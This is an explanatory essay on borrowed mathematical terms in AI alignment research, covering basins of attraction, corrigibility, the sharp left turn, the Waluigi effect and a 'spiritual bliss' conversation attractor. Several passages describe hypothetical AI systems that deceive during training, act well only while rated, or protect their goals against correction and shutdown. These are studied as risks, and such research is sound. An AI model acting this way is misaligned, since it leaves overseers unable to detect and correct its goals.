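# Borrowed mathematical words in AI alignment research: attractors, basins, phase transitions and optimization pressure

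## What the words mean in mathematics and physics

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. Many of its arguments use words from mathematics and physics. In these arguments, an "attractor" is a pattern that an AI system keeps falling back into, a "phase transition" is a sudden gain in ability, and "optimization pressure" is the strength with which training shapes a model. In their home fields, most of these words have definitions that apply only under certain conditions. Alignment writers have often used a word before anyone had written equations for it, and sometimes the equations never followed, so it can be hard to tell whether an author is stating a result or offering an analogy.

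A much-repeated example comes from *Corrigibility* (2017), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: "Corrigibility marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes." Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept, or help with, correction by the people responsible for it. Christiano argued that a roughly corrigible system would want its successors to be more corrigible still, so developers need only get close to corrigibility. He calls the argument "not at all formal". *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), an essay critical of the idea, still describes it as the motivation for much of "prosaic" alignment research, meaning work on systems built with roughly today's machine learning.

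Christiano's sentence can't be true or false until four things are specified. The first is the set of possible states, which might be the settings of a neural network, the preferences of an agent, or the designs in a lineage of agents. The second is the process that moves the system from one state to the next. Training, repairs by engineers and an AI system's design of its own successor are different processes, and there is no reason to expect them to share a basin. The third is which states count as "acceptable outcomes", and the fourth is how to measure whether a basin is "broad". Christiano partly concedes the fourth point. He allows that some "small" changes in the space of possible minds would push the agent off its path, and he proposes parametrizing agents so that their likely successors are safer. The breadth of the basin therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates, which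 nobody had yet made in 2017.

### Dynamical systems, attractors and basins

A dynamical system is a space of states together with a rule for how the state changes. Berglund (2001) considers two kinds of rule in the ETH Zürich lecture notes *Geometrical Theory of Dynamical Systems*. A map F takes each state to the next in discrete steps, so that x_{k+1} = F(x_k). A differential equation, dx/dt = f(x), gives the velocity at every state. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so F(x*) = x* for a map and f(x*) = 0 for a differential equation.

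An attractor is a set of states towards which a system moves from all nearby starting points, so the system returns to it after a small disturbance. It can be a single fixed point, a loop that the system circles forever, or a far more complicated set. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point.

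Mathematicians have no single agreed definition of an attractor. Angeli, Hirsch and Sontag (2007), in *Attractors in coherent systems of differential equations*, trace the word to a 1955 textbook, where it may have had its first mathematical use and meant only a stable equilibrium. Many definitions have followed, and they quote a reviewer's remark that none is generally accepted. Alignment writers therefore can't be faulted for departing from a standard one. The definitions do usually require that nearby states approach the attractor, and many systems fail that condition. A frictionless pendulum hanging at rest is stable in an ordinary sense, because a small push produces only a small swing, but that swing never dies away. Berglund shows that frictionless mechanical systems in general preserve volume in the space of states, so a cloud of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink.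 As Angeli, Hirsch and Sontag note, such systems have no attractors. Calling a disposition stable is therefore a different claim from calling it an attractor.

A starting point may not lie in any basin. Rothman's notes for an MIT course, *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics* (2022), begin with the equation dx/dt = x² − 1. It has an attractor at −1 and an unstable fixed point at 1, and any solution that starts above 1 goes to infinity.

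### A worked example: how wide and how strong

The equation dx/dt = x − x³ is about the simplest system with two attractors. Its fixed points are −1, 0 and 1, where the right-hand side is zero. At x = 0.5 the velocity is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so the state moves up towards 1. At x = 2 the velocity is 2 − 8 = −6, so the state moves down towards 1. Every positive starting point leads to 1 and, by symmetry, every negative one leads to −1. The point 0 is in neither basin. A system that starts exactly there stays there, but the slightest nudge sends it towards 1 or −1.

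The slope of the right-hand side at an attractor determines how quickly the system returns after a small displacement. Rothman derives the general rule that a small displacement from a fixed point shrinks exponentially if the slope there is negative, over a characteristic time of one divided by the size of the slope. In this example the slope is 1 − 3x², which equals −2 at the attractor x = 1, so the characteristic time is one half.

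Multiplying the equation by a positive constant k gives dx/dt = k(x − x³). The attractors and basins stay where they were, but the rate of return near each attractor becomes 2k. With k = 100 the system returns a hundred times faster than in the original equation, and with k = 0.01 a hundred times more slowly. The width of a basin therefore doesn't show how strong the pull is. Nor can the width be inferred from the strength of the pull near the attractor. The equation dx/dt = −10(x + 1)(x − 0.9)(x − 1) also has attractors at 1 and −1, and its slope at 1 is again −2, so an observer who tried only tiny disturbances around 1 could not tell it from the original. But its unstable point is at 0.9, so a state pushed from 1 down to 0.8 never returns to 1, as it would in the original system.

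An experiment showing that small perturbations die away is weak evidence that a basin is broad, because it provides evidence about the pull near the attractor but little about where the basin's edge is. Rothman describes a related case as "stable to small perturbations, but not to large".

*Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping cascades* (2020) measures a basin's breadth by the probability that the system returns to a given attractor after a disturbance, which may be large. Researchers estimate this probability by starting the model from many random states and counting the fraction that end up at the attractor. The random starts must cover the space of initial conditions well and uniformly, but researchers still have to choose which region to cover. In the worked example, the attractor at 1 scores one half if the starts are drawn evenly between −2 and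 2, and three quarters if they are drawn evenly between −1 and 3, even though the system is the same.

How long a system takes to reach an attractor can matter as much as which attractor it reaches. The exact solution, derived in the University of Michigan lecture notes for Math 558, implies that a start at 0.5 needs about 1.3 units of time to reach 0.9, while a start at 0.01 needs about 5.3, although both lie in the same basin. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) defines "basin-time" as the part of a basin from which the system returns within a set time limit, and also considers the expected and slowest rates of return after a random disturbance. A claim that an AI system "will be drawn back" to good behaviour would need a similar time limit before anyone could rely on it, because the system could do damage before it returned.

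### Loss landscapes and gradient descent

A neural network computes its output using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss landscape is the network's error on its training data, treated as a height over the space of all possible weights. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction in which the error falls most steeply. In practice each step usually relies on a random sample of the data, so the path is noisy. The worked example fits this picture because x − x³ is the negative of the slope of the curve V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has valleys at 1 and −1 and a hump at 0.

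Whether a point is an attractor depends on the update rule as well as the landscape, which is easy to miss when "basin" is only a picture. Gradient descent takes finite steps, so it is a map, and according to the Michigan notes, a fixed point of a map attracts if the slope of F there lies between −1 and 1. For steps of size s on the two-valley curve, the slope at x = 1 is 1 − 2s. Once s exceeds 1, steps near the bottom of the valley overshoot it by more each time, so the bottom is no longer an attractor even though the valley has the same shape.

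Machine learning also uses "basin" in a second sense, different from a basin of attraction. A flat basin is a region of weights around a minimum in which the training error stays low. On the two-valley curve, the region around 1 where the height stays within 0.01 of the minimum runs from about 0.89 to 1.10, while the basin of attraction is the whole positive half of the line. Making the curve a hundred times taller shrinks the flat basin to a tenth of its width but, for a system that moves continuously downhill, leaves the basin of attraction unchanged.

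### Phase transitions and the need for infinity

In physics, a phase transition is a point where the free energy of a very large system, or one of its derivatives, jumps as a control parameter varies. The control parameter is the quantity the experimenter adjusts, such as temperature or an applied magnetic field. The order parameter is the quantity whose change marks the new phase, such as the magnetization of iron.

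*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains where free energy comes from. A system at temperature T can be in many configurations, and each configuration c has an energy H(c). Its probability is proportional to e^(−H(c)/T), so low-energy configurations are more likely, especially at low temperatures. The sum of these exponentials over all configurations is Z, and the free energy is F = −T ln Z. Statistical learning theory also has a free energy, in which a network's weights take the place of physical configurations.

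Kadanoff concludes from this definition that no finite system of this kind can have a phase transition. If the number of configurations is finite, Z is a finite sum of exponentials, which is always positive and varies smoothly with temperature and field. The logarithm of a smooth positive quantity is also smooth, so neither F nor any of its derivatives has a jump. Only an infinite sum can produce one. Physicists took some time to agree on this. According to a recollection that Kadanoff quotes, the audience at a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals could not agree on whether a sum like Z could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

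A simplified model of a magnet shows how the jump emerges. It has N atomic spins, each worth +1 or −1, locked together so that they always point the same way. In a magnetic field h, measured relative to temperature, their average value is tanh(Nh). At h = 0.01, a single spin averages 0.01, a hundred locked spins average 0.76, and ten thousand average so close to 1 that no instrument could detect the difference. For every finite N, the curve still passes smoothly through zero, but it gets steeper as N grows and becomes discontinuous only in the limit of infinite N.

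Real iron is finite, yet it still magnetizes. Kadanoff concludes that phase transitions are, strictly, an extrapolation that physicists make from large bodies to infinite ones. In *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, however, Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) define when a finite system counts as large and argue that such a system correctly represents a transition as an "incipient singularity". On either view, the change should sharpen in a predictable way as the system grows, so a steep curve from a system of one size is not enough evidence of a phase transition.

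An S-shaped curve is even weaker evidence of a transition, because it can appear when no control parameter varies and no fixed point changes its stability. Rothman's notes give an example in the equation for a population that grows until it fills its environment. Plotted against time, the population rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

A bifurcation is similar to a phase transition but needs no infinity. In dx/dt = rx − x³, there is one attractor, at 0, when r is below zero. When r rises past zero, that point becomes unstable and two new attractors appear, one on either side. Rothman points out that the corresponding two-valley curve also appears in the physics of magnets, with r corresponding to temperature. It appears there in mean field theory, an approximation in which each particle responds to the average effect of the others. Kadanoff (2010) notes in *Theories of Matter* that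 this approximation does not follow the rule that a sharp transition requires an infinity. Some alignment writers who say "phase transition" may well mean a bifurcation. That usage is legitimate, but it requires an equation of motion and a parameter that varies.

### Optimization, and three stages of a borrowed word

Optimizing means choosing the option in a stated set that best meets a stated objective. Changing the set or the objective can change the answer. The two-valley curve is lowest at 1 and −1, for example, but among numbers no smaller than 2 it is lowest at 2. A process that moves downhill may not find the optimum. Adding 0.1x to the curve makes the left-hand valley deeper, but a system that starts at 0.5 still settles in the right-hand valley, near 0.95. "Optimization pressure" is an informal name for how strongly a process pushes outcomes towards a target, and there are several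 competing ways to measure it.

Borrowed words can be sorted into three stages. This scheme is cruder than the theories of analogy in the philosophy of science, but it is enough for most cases. A word is at the metaphor stage when it doesn't refer to a quantity, something that could be larger or smaller. Christiano's "broad basin" was at this stage in 2017, though his post gives reasons for the picture and the picture may be right.

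An operational measure defines a quantity, so the test is whether anyone can actually measure it. Basin stability can be measured for a climate model because a computer can run the model from thousands of starting states. Nobody knows how to draw a random sample from "the space of possible minds", so basin stability couldn't be measured there. Even when a quantity can be measured, the measurement doesn't explain why it has the value it does.

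A formal model consists of equations that entail testable consequences for the system in question, including some that its author did not put in. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ does this fairly well. It entails a return rate of 2 and a critical step size of 1 for gradient descent, though neither is written into it. If a real system broke those predictions, the equation would be the wrong one for that system. A model that is fitted to a curve and entails nothing beyond that curve is not a formal model in this sense.

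A proved theorem may not apply to the system under discussion. Ernst Ising correctly calculated the free energy of a line of spins in which each interacts with its neighbours, and found no phase transition, however long the line. Rudolf Peierls and Robert Griffiths later proved that the same model on a two-dimensional grid does magnetize when it is cold enough. It would therefore be wrong to use Ising's result to argue that a sheet of iron cannot become a magnet, because his calculation applies only to a line.

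## The basin of attraction around corrigibility

Christiano's *Corrigibility* begins with the problem that an agent able to design its own successor will usually prefer one that shares its preferences. If the agent is slightly wrong about what people want, it will pass the mistake on, and its successor may add more. Developers would then have to get an AI system's goals exactly right at the start.

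Christiano thinks a corrigible agent would escape this problem. His corrigible agent acts on the short-term preferences of its overseer, the person or group responsible for it, and those preferences include wanting the agent to remain correctable. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to, and it can predict that preference without a detailed model of human values. When it designs a successor, it tries to give the successor the overseer's preferences rather than a copy of its own. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it will know that the overseer would like this rough picture to get better. Each successor should therefore be closer to what the overseer wants than the one before, so developers only need to get the first agent close enough for the process to start.

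The argument depends on why the agent accepts correction. Suppose an agent has long-term goals that nearly match the overseer's, and it accepts correction only because doing so currently serves those goals. Christiano says that even a slight divergence would turn such an agent and its overseer into adversaries. So on his account, there is no basin around this kind of corrigibility, however well the agent behaves while the goals still agree.

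### The dynamical system behind the image

Christiano's argument implies a map in the sense defined earlier, x_{t+1} = F(x_t), although he wrote no equations. The state x is the design of the current agent, including its preferences, and one step produces the next version. In Christiano's main case, the current agent designs the next version. He also applies the idea to amplification, his proposal for building a more capable compound agent out of weaker ones. Other writers count a round of testing and retraining by engineers as a step.

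The source of the restoring force depends on which process changes the agent. When the agent redesigns itself, it supplies the force because it wants to become more corrigible. When engineers redesign it, they supply the force by finding and fixing flaws, and the agent only has to report what it knows and not interfere. Training supplies a restoring force only if the training objective rewards corrigibility, and nobody knows how to write an objective that reliably does. A deceptive agent can act the same way as a corrigible one during training and get the same score.

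The simplest equation for all this tracks one number, e, the gap between what the agent is disposed to do and what its overseer wants. If each step removes a fraction r of the gap and introduces a new error of size n, then

e_{t+1} = (1 − r)e_t + n.

The gap settles at n/r, which is zero only if redesign introduces no new errors. With r = 0.1 and n = 0.02, it settles at 0.2. If the agent stops cooperating once the gap exceeds 0.15, a system that starts with no error will cross that line at the fourteenth step, even though it removes a tenth of its error at every step. If r were 0.2, the gap would settle at 0.1 and the system would be safe.

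Christiano says that a compound agent will keep trying to correct drift in its values unless the drift is large enough to disrupt its corrigibility. In this toy model, his claim concerns the relative sizes of r, n and the threshold. He gives reasons to think r is positive, but his conclusion also depends on n being small and the threshold being high, and he doesn't estimate any of the three in the post.

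### Staying corrigible and becoming corrigible

People who talk about a basin of corrigibility often conflate two claims. The first is that a fully corrigible system will stay corrigible, because it will notice and repair any drift. The second is that a partly corrigible system will help its developers make it fully corrigible. The first can be true when the second is false, as in the earlier example where a system resting at 1 recovered from small disturbances but one that started at 0.8 never reached 1. The second claim requires that there be no other resting points nearby, such as systems that would defend a flawed version of corrigibility.

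A possible example of such a resting place, taken from the online debate, is an AI system that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception will almost never matter, so in tests the system looks more than 99.9% corrigible. But it has a reason to stop its supervisor from removing the exception, and will use its abilities to do so. A defender of the basin can answer that this system was never nearly corrigible in the relevant sense. That may be right, but the defender then needs a definition of "nearly corrigible" that doesn't just mean "will end up corrigible", or the basin claim becomes true by definition.

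A corrigible assistant could become less corrigible by adopting its supervisor's concerns. For example, it might learn that its supervisor cares deeply about a friend and come to care about the friend too. It then resolves to help the supervisor with everything except harming the friend, and it will protect that goal from correction. Defenders of the claim that corrigible agents stay corrigible reply that this is ordinary goal drift, which threatens any goal, and that more intelligent agents should be better at preventing it. Critics agree that the problem is general but don't think this helps. They care about whether a system learns to keep its goals stable before or after it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and making systems more capable doesn't obviously change the order.

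### Does the pull have to work in every direction?

A modern neural network has billions of weights, and an agent's beliefs and habits can change along many dimensions, perhaps a million. For corrigibility to be an attractor, the system must return to it after a deviation along any of them, and each additional dimension makes this less likely. If the dimensions were independent and each had a 99.999% chance of being stable, the chance that all million were stable would be about one in 22,000.

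The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the dimensions are independent. The ground around the bottom of a valley has to slope upwards in infinitely many directions, yet valleys exist because the same geological processes shape the slopes in every direction. Defenders of the basin say that a single mechanism would likewise protect corrigibility in every dimension. They argue that an intelligent agent that wants to remain corrigible won't choose changes that make it less so, even if most possible changes would.

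This reply defeats the bare counting argument, I think it is fair to say, but it leaves a narrower objection standing.

The mechanism covers only deviations that the agent can detect and still regards as bad. Learning can change the agent's ability to monitor itself, its desire to be corrigible, or its understanding of corrigibility, and the agent can't foresee the effects of an insight it hasn't had yet.

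A two-dimensional example shows why one uncovered direction is enough to cause trouble. Let u and v be deviations from corrigibility of two different kinds. At each step, u is multiplied by 0.9 and v by 1.05:

u_{t+1} = 0.9u_t and v_{t+1} = 1.05v_t.

After 20 steps, u has shrunk to 0.12 times its original size and v has grown to 2.65 times. Only starting points where v is exactly zero lead back to the centre, so the "basin" is a line with no width.

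The failure can be hard to see. Suppose the system starts with u = 1 and v = 0.1. Its distance from the centre falls for the first 17 steps, from about 1.00 to 0.28, because the large deviation is shrinking faster than the small one is growing. The distance then rises, and by step 48 it is greater than at the start, although an observer who could measure only u would see improvement at every step.

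Defenders can reply by adding a corrective mechanism to the example. If it multiplies every deviation by a further 0.85 at each step, the growth factor for v falls from 1.05 to about 0.89 and the centre becomes a true attractor. But the mechanism has to act on v, so something has to detect v first.

### Whether the overseer's own values are sound

Even a perfect return to corrigibility would leave the system dependent on its overseer. Wei Dai raised this problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). An overseer and a corrigible AI system together form a larger agent, whose preferences may be a distorted version of the overseer's true preferences. The overseer might give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, avoid arguments against their own moral beliefs, or be careless about messages that an AI system has optimized to persuade them.

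Dai concludes that corrigibility is safe only if there is also a broad basin around the overseer's true values, so that the overseer and the AI system can start with distorted values and still converge on the right ones. That assumption weakens Christiano's case for aiming at corrigibility rather than teaching an AI system human values directly, because a broad basin around those values would also correct small errors in direct teaching.

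The alignment researcher Abram Demski answered that there probably is a broad basin "if we're appropriately careful in some sense". He described it as very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. Being careful might mean building a system that works out values in roughly the way people do, and that checks its reasoning for mistakes using its current best idea of what counts as a mistake. If the system starts close enough to the human position, it could eliminate mistakes faster than it introduces them. In the one-number model above, this means that r is large compared with n. Dai worried that people wouldn't be careful. He estimated that about three people were working on the relevant philosophical questions in relation to AI risk, and called that estimate generous.

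### The claim that only capability has an attractor

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used the same image to argue for pessimism in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argued that "good capabilities form something like an attractor well" because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system pushed far enough in any of them will slide towards general competence. But he wrote that the well has "a free parameter", which is whatever the system is optimizing for, and that there is "no analogous alignment well to slide into".

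He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to work far outside its training conditions but its good behaviour does not carry over. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but they evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to maximize descendants. When people became intelligent enough to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

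MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, contains a similar argument, though its central passages on this point don't use the word "attractor". Yudkowsky says a "relatively simple core structure" explains why general intelligence works, but there is no analogous truth about "a simple core of alignment". His reason is that training can correct a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, whereas a system with the wrong goal may do just as well on every test in training, so nothing corrects it. He says there are "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints" for goals, meaning many goals that a system would endorse on reflection. This is a weaker claim than calling those goals attractors, because a fixed point need not attract anything, as the pendulum example showed.

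In the terms of the two-multiplier example, Soares's picture has a multiplier below 1 for errors in competence and exactly 1 for errors in the goal. Training pulls every system towards competence and leaves its goal where it was. Soares and Christiano are describing different processes, so their claims don't directly contradict each other. Soares and Yudkowsky are mostly talking about an outside process, such as training or natural selection, that shapes an agent. Christiano is talking about an agent that already wants to help its overseer and is choosing what to become.

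They do disagree about what happens to such an agent as it grows more capable. Soares thinks competence brings incentives, such as the incentive to survive, that work against any disposition to accept shutdown. Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural" to reasoning about consequences. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't try to bring it about. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, so it never becomes a separate principle that the agent could reconsider and reject.

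The evidence for a capability attractor is thin. Yudkowsky relies heavily on human evolution, which he describes as the only known case of an outer process producing general intelligence. The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* lists several replies to the argument, including Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and Beren Millidge's *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). Soares concedes that sceptics of his model are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available. Neither he nor Yudkowsky specifies a state space or a way to measure the pull, so the attractor is still a metaphor here too.

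### Research that rests on the idea

Christiano says the basin is an important part of his optimism about amplification. Each round of amplification could shift a system's values slightly, and he wanted to show that some good property survives every round. With a basin, he could focus on separate events that knock the system out of it instead of worrying about every slight change. He was less confident that anyone could define the property, and put the odds at about even that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

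The most direct successor is Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST, which the MIRI researcher Max Harms proposed in June 2024. Earlier proposals mostly tried to add corrigibility to an agent with some other goal, which gave the agent reasons to resist correction. Harms proposed making corrigibility the only goal. He argued that an almost-corrigible system would then have no goal to protect and would help its creators modify it, "thus forming an attractor-basin around corrigibility". In this account, much of the movement toward corrigibility comes from the creators' changes to the system, whereas Christiano emphasized the agent's own choice of successor.

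Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, turned the proposal into a research agenda. It includes the "Corrigibility Attractor Hypothesis", that a system trained only for corrigibility might find it useful to become better at empowering the people it serves. They propose training models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and testing whether corrigible behaviour survives long periods of operation and further training in other abilities. These tests would bring the idea closer to an operational measure, but the paper reports no results.

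Harms also tried to express corrigibility as a formula. He defined a person's power as how well things turn out, by a given set of values, when the person acts on those values, minus how well they turn out, by the same values, when the person acts on a different set. A corrigible agent would try to increase this difference. In 2025 Harms reported a serious flaw. The subtracted term describes the normal situation, in which a person acts on their actual values, so an agent could raise its score by making that situation as bad as possible. He recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. Even a sound formula would have defined the centre of the basin but not its width.

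Roger Dearnaley took a different approach in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, where he tried to estimate the size of a basin around full alignment with human values. He gives three conditions for a system to converge. It must be willing to revise its goals, and to keep revising them as long as they are significantly wrong. It must care about what people want when it revises them. And the revisions must make net progress without taking the system out of the basin.

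The last condition comes close to restating what convergence means, but the others are informative. Dearnaley notes that a system can't use its present goals to judge whether to replace them, because keeping them will always come out best by that standard. He then lists the steps of an argument that might persuade an AI system to learn human values, along with the background knowledge each step requires, and suggests testing language models on them. On this account, the basin's size depends on how much a system has to know and accept. Researchers could begin to measure this, although a system that understands an argument may still not act on it.

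### Gillen's cargo ship

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, from December 2025, is the most detailed criticism of the basin idea. Gillen accepts that engineers usually succeed by building something, watching it fail and fixing it, and that corrigibility is meant to let them do this safely with AI. He objects that they will fix the problems they can see and then stop making progress.

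He asks the reader to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The ship will have to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake will reveal leaks, drag and poor handling, which the builders can fix easily. But the lake can't produce the stresses of a storm or show what salt and rust will do to the bolts. To deal with those, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. If they only fix what goes wrong on the lake, the ship may still sink at sea.

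In Gillen's analogy, the lake stands for a laboratory where the AI system has little control over its situation and hasn't thought much about improving itself. The storm stands for its situation after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. By then it may have discovered desires it had no reason to consider before, or dropped habits that used to keep its behaviour acceptable. Engineers would have trouble anticipating these changes, and retraining might not help. If they train a system not to show some bad behaviour, the behaviour will go away, but they won't know whether they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test.

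Gillen describes this as a feedback loop running out of fuel, the fuel being roughly the supply of problems that people can detect and understand. One way to picture this is the two-multiplier example, in which engineers reduce u, which they can measure, until there is nothing left to measure, while v keeps growing. A cooperative AI system would report v if it could, but Gillen thinks it would mostly be guessing about its own future, as the engineers are. He concludes that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail".

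That conclusion is much stronger than the ship example alone can support. Gillen reached it by imagining designs for an intelligent system and listing flaws that would pass every test and cause trouble later. He admits that searching for flaws could lead him to overestimate the risk, and that gaps in his understanding of future systems make bias harder to avoid. He also grants that every problem caught improves the odds somewhat. His disagreement with supporters of the iterative approach is therefore largely about how soon the improvement levels off, which neither side has measured.

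### Replies to Gillen

Seth Herd, who had earlier expressed some optimism about a basin, now largely agreed with Gillen. He wrote that there "really isn't much of a basin" and that a system would be on its developers' side only until it discovered that its goals differed from theirs. But he thought a lot was still uncertain, and that fairly small changes to current methods might be enough. Herd also suggested that optimists might disagree with the ship analogy because they think the ocean is much like the lake, in which case a ship built to twice the strength the lake requires would be fine.

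Another commenter asked why there could be no middle ground, in which a system begins to meet the new conditions, notices that something is going wrong and tells its overseers while it still wants to. Gillen replied that most of his examples were more abrupt than this, and that people usually realize all at once that they don't endorse a habit. The commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy and that overseers could sometimes catch the change in time. A restoring force can work only if the change is gradual and has warning signs like these.

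Dearnaley defended the basin more fully. He said shipbuilders can put damaged joints in warm seawater, produce ten years of corrosion in about a month, and then test the joints' strength. He also expected a more capable AI system to do more of the corrective work itself, so the loop could continue past the limits of human ability. Gillen answered that extrapolating from safe tests to unsafe settings takes more theoretical understanding than the field has. The seawater test partly supports both men, because builders can reproduce some ocean conditions in advance, but only if they already know to test for salt and rust.

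Part of their dispute was about the word "corrigible". Dearnaley meant a system that accepts correction because it is uncertain what people want, and he was content for it to defer less as it learned more. Gillen wanted a system that stays correctable even if its designers made mistakes in setting its goals. Dearnaley's system might converge on good values and leave Gillen's basin on the way, so the two could agree about its whole path and still disagree about whether corrigibility was an attractor.

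Harms still favoured CAST over other targets in 2025, but he had been persuaded that the image of a basin makes careful iteration look easier than it is likely to be. When people picture a ball rolling downhill towards corrigibility, they arrange possible minds by how corrigible they are. If they arranged them by design instead, two equally corrigible minds might be far apart, and a small change to one might greatly change its corrigibility. A nearly corrigible network might even need a completely different architecture to become fully corrigible, so it could be near the basin's centre in the first arrangement and far from it in the second. Christiano had said in 2017 that someone would have to choose the right coordinates, and Harms argues that people who picture the rolling ball assume someone already has.

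### What a measurement would involve

No experiment or formal model from 2026 appears to measure whether an AI system returns to corrigibility after a disturbance. Introducing an interview with Harms, the podcast host Robert Wiblin says Harms notes that essentially no empirical work has followed CAST, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it. But the image is still in use, and essays were linking to Christiano's post as late as July 2026.

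The method of basin stability described earlier suggests a possible experiment. Researchers could take a model that behaves corrigibly, retrain many copies to be slightly less corrigible in different ways, and put each copy through the same number of rounds of redesign. In some runs the model would propose the changes, and in others engineers would make them without its help. Comparing these runs would show whether the model or the engineers were correcting the deviations. The fraction of copies that recovered would measure the basin's breadth for that model, set of disturbances and method of redesign. The researchers would need a test of corrigibility that a deceptive model couldn't pass, or they would count copies that had learned to hide their deviations as recovered.

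## Attractor states in conversations between language models

Claims about attractors in conversations began as an argument about fictional characters. They are much easier to test than claims about a basin around corrigibility, because a researcher can start the same conversation with a chatbot two hundred times and see where it ends up, while nobody can draw a random sample from the space of possible minds.

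### The Waluigi argument

In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, posted transcripts in which it became rude or hostile partway through a conversation. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) explained this by treating a language model as a simulator of whoever might have written the text so far. A prompt that describes a polite, honest assistant leaves the model with a weighted mixture of characters who fit the description, and each new line changes the weights roughly as Bayes' rule would. Some of these characters are sincere, while others are only pretending. Nardo calls a sincere character a "luigi" and its hidden opposite a "waluigi", after the Nintendo hero Luigi and his villainous double.

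Nardo gives several reasons why the waluigis should have substantial weight in the mixture. Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them, and stories with a hero usually also have a villain with the opposite traits. Describing a character in detail also takes a lot of information, but describing its opposite takes only a little more, because each trait is just reversed.

Nardo then conjectures that the "waluigi eigen-simulacra are attractor states of the LLM." The argument is that a luigi never says hostile things, so one hostile line removes every luigi from the mixture. Polite lines can't remove the waluigis, because a waluigi can pretend to be polite. Nardo reports that in the known transcripts Bing switched from polite to rude but never back, as the conjecture predicts.

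Commenters objected that polite replies still count as evidence for a luigi. Suppose a luigi is always polite, a waluigi is polite half the time, and the two start with equal weight. Each polite reply then doubles the odds of the luigi, so after ten of them the waluigi's share has fallen to 1 in 1,025. Half of all conversations never turn hostile, however long they last, because they come from the luigi.

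Other commenters defended Nardo by pointing out that a language model can read only a limited amount of text, called its context window. If the window holds ten replies, the waluigi's share can't fall below 1 in 1,025, because older evidence drops out. A conversation that is still polite after ten replies then has a 1 in 2,050 chance of turning at each further reply, so it will turn eventually. This defence works within the toy model, but the wait depends on the size of the window. If the window holds twenty replies, the average wait rises from about two thousand replies to about two million, so the change might never happen in practice.

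Nardo accepted much of the criticism and wrote that "maybe 'attractor' is the wrong technical word to use here". The suggested replacement was "approximately-absorbing classes", meaning sets of states that a random process rarely leaves. An absorbing state can be like a trapdoor in a level floor. Someone who wanders for long enough will fall through it, but nothing draws them towards it, whereas an attractor draws in states from all around. Nardo added that the turn to a waluigi wasn't inevitable after all, because a luigi could first enter a different absorbing class, such as endlessly repeating one word.

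Nardo also argued that training on human ratings would not remove deceptive waluigis and might make them more common, since they behave well whenever someone is rating them. A commenter replied that the same is true of a character who plans to behave well and then rant about toaster ovens. Such a character has no advantage over a sincere one if it never reveals itself during training. Another reader suspected that the examples of sudden turns were cherry-picked. Nardo had called the conjecture tentative, and only the theoretical argument and the Bing transcripts supported it. A later essay, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, calls it the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture" to distinguish it from the more modest claim that training a model to have some trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit.

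### The "spiritual bliss" state

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report released with the model) used the word "attractor" for a pattern that researchers had repeatedly observed when two copies of the model talked to each other. The researchers left the copies to talk with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely and then to write in spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or empty space that stood for silence.

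Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. A spiral emoji appeared in 16.5% of the transcripts, but one transcript contained 2,725 of them. Anthropic called the pattern "a remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" and said that it had emerged without intentional training.

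*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies a figure of more than 90% to the whole progression from philosophy through gratitude to symbols. But Anthropic gave its 90–100% figure only for the talk of consciousness, and wrote "most" for the later themes.

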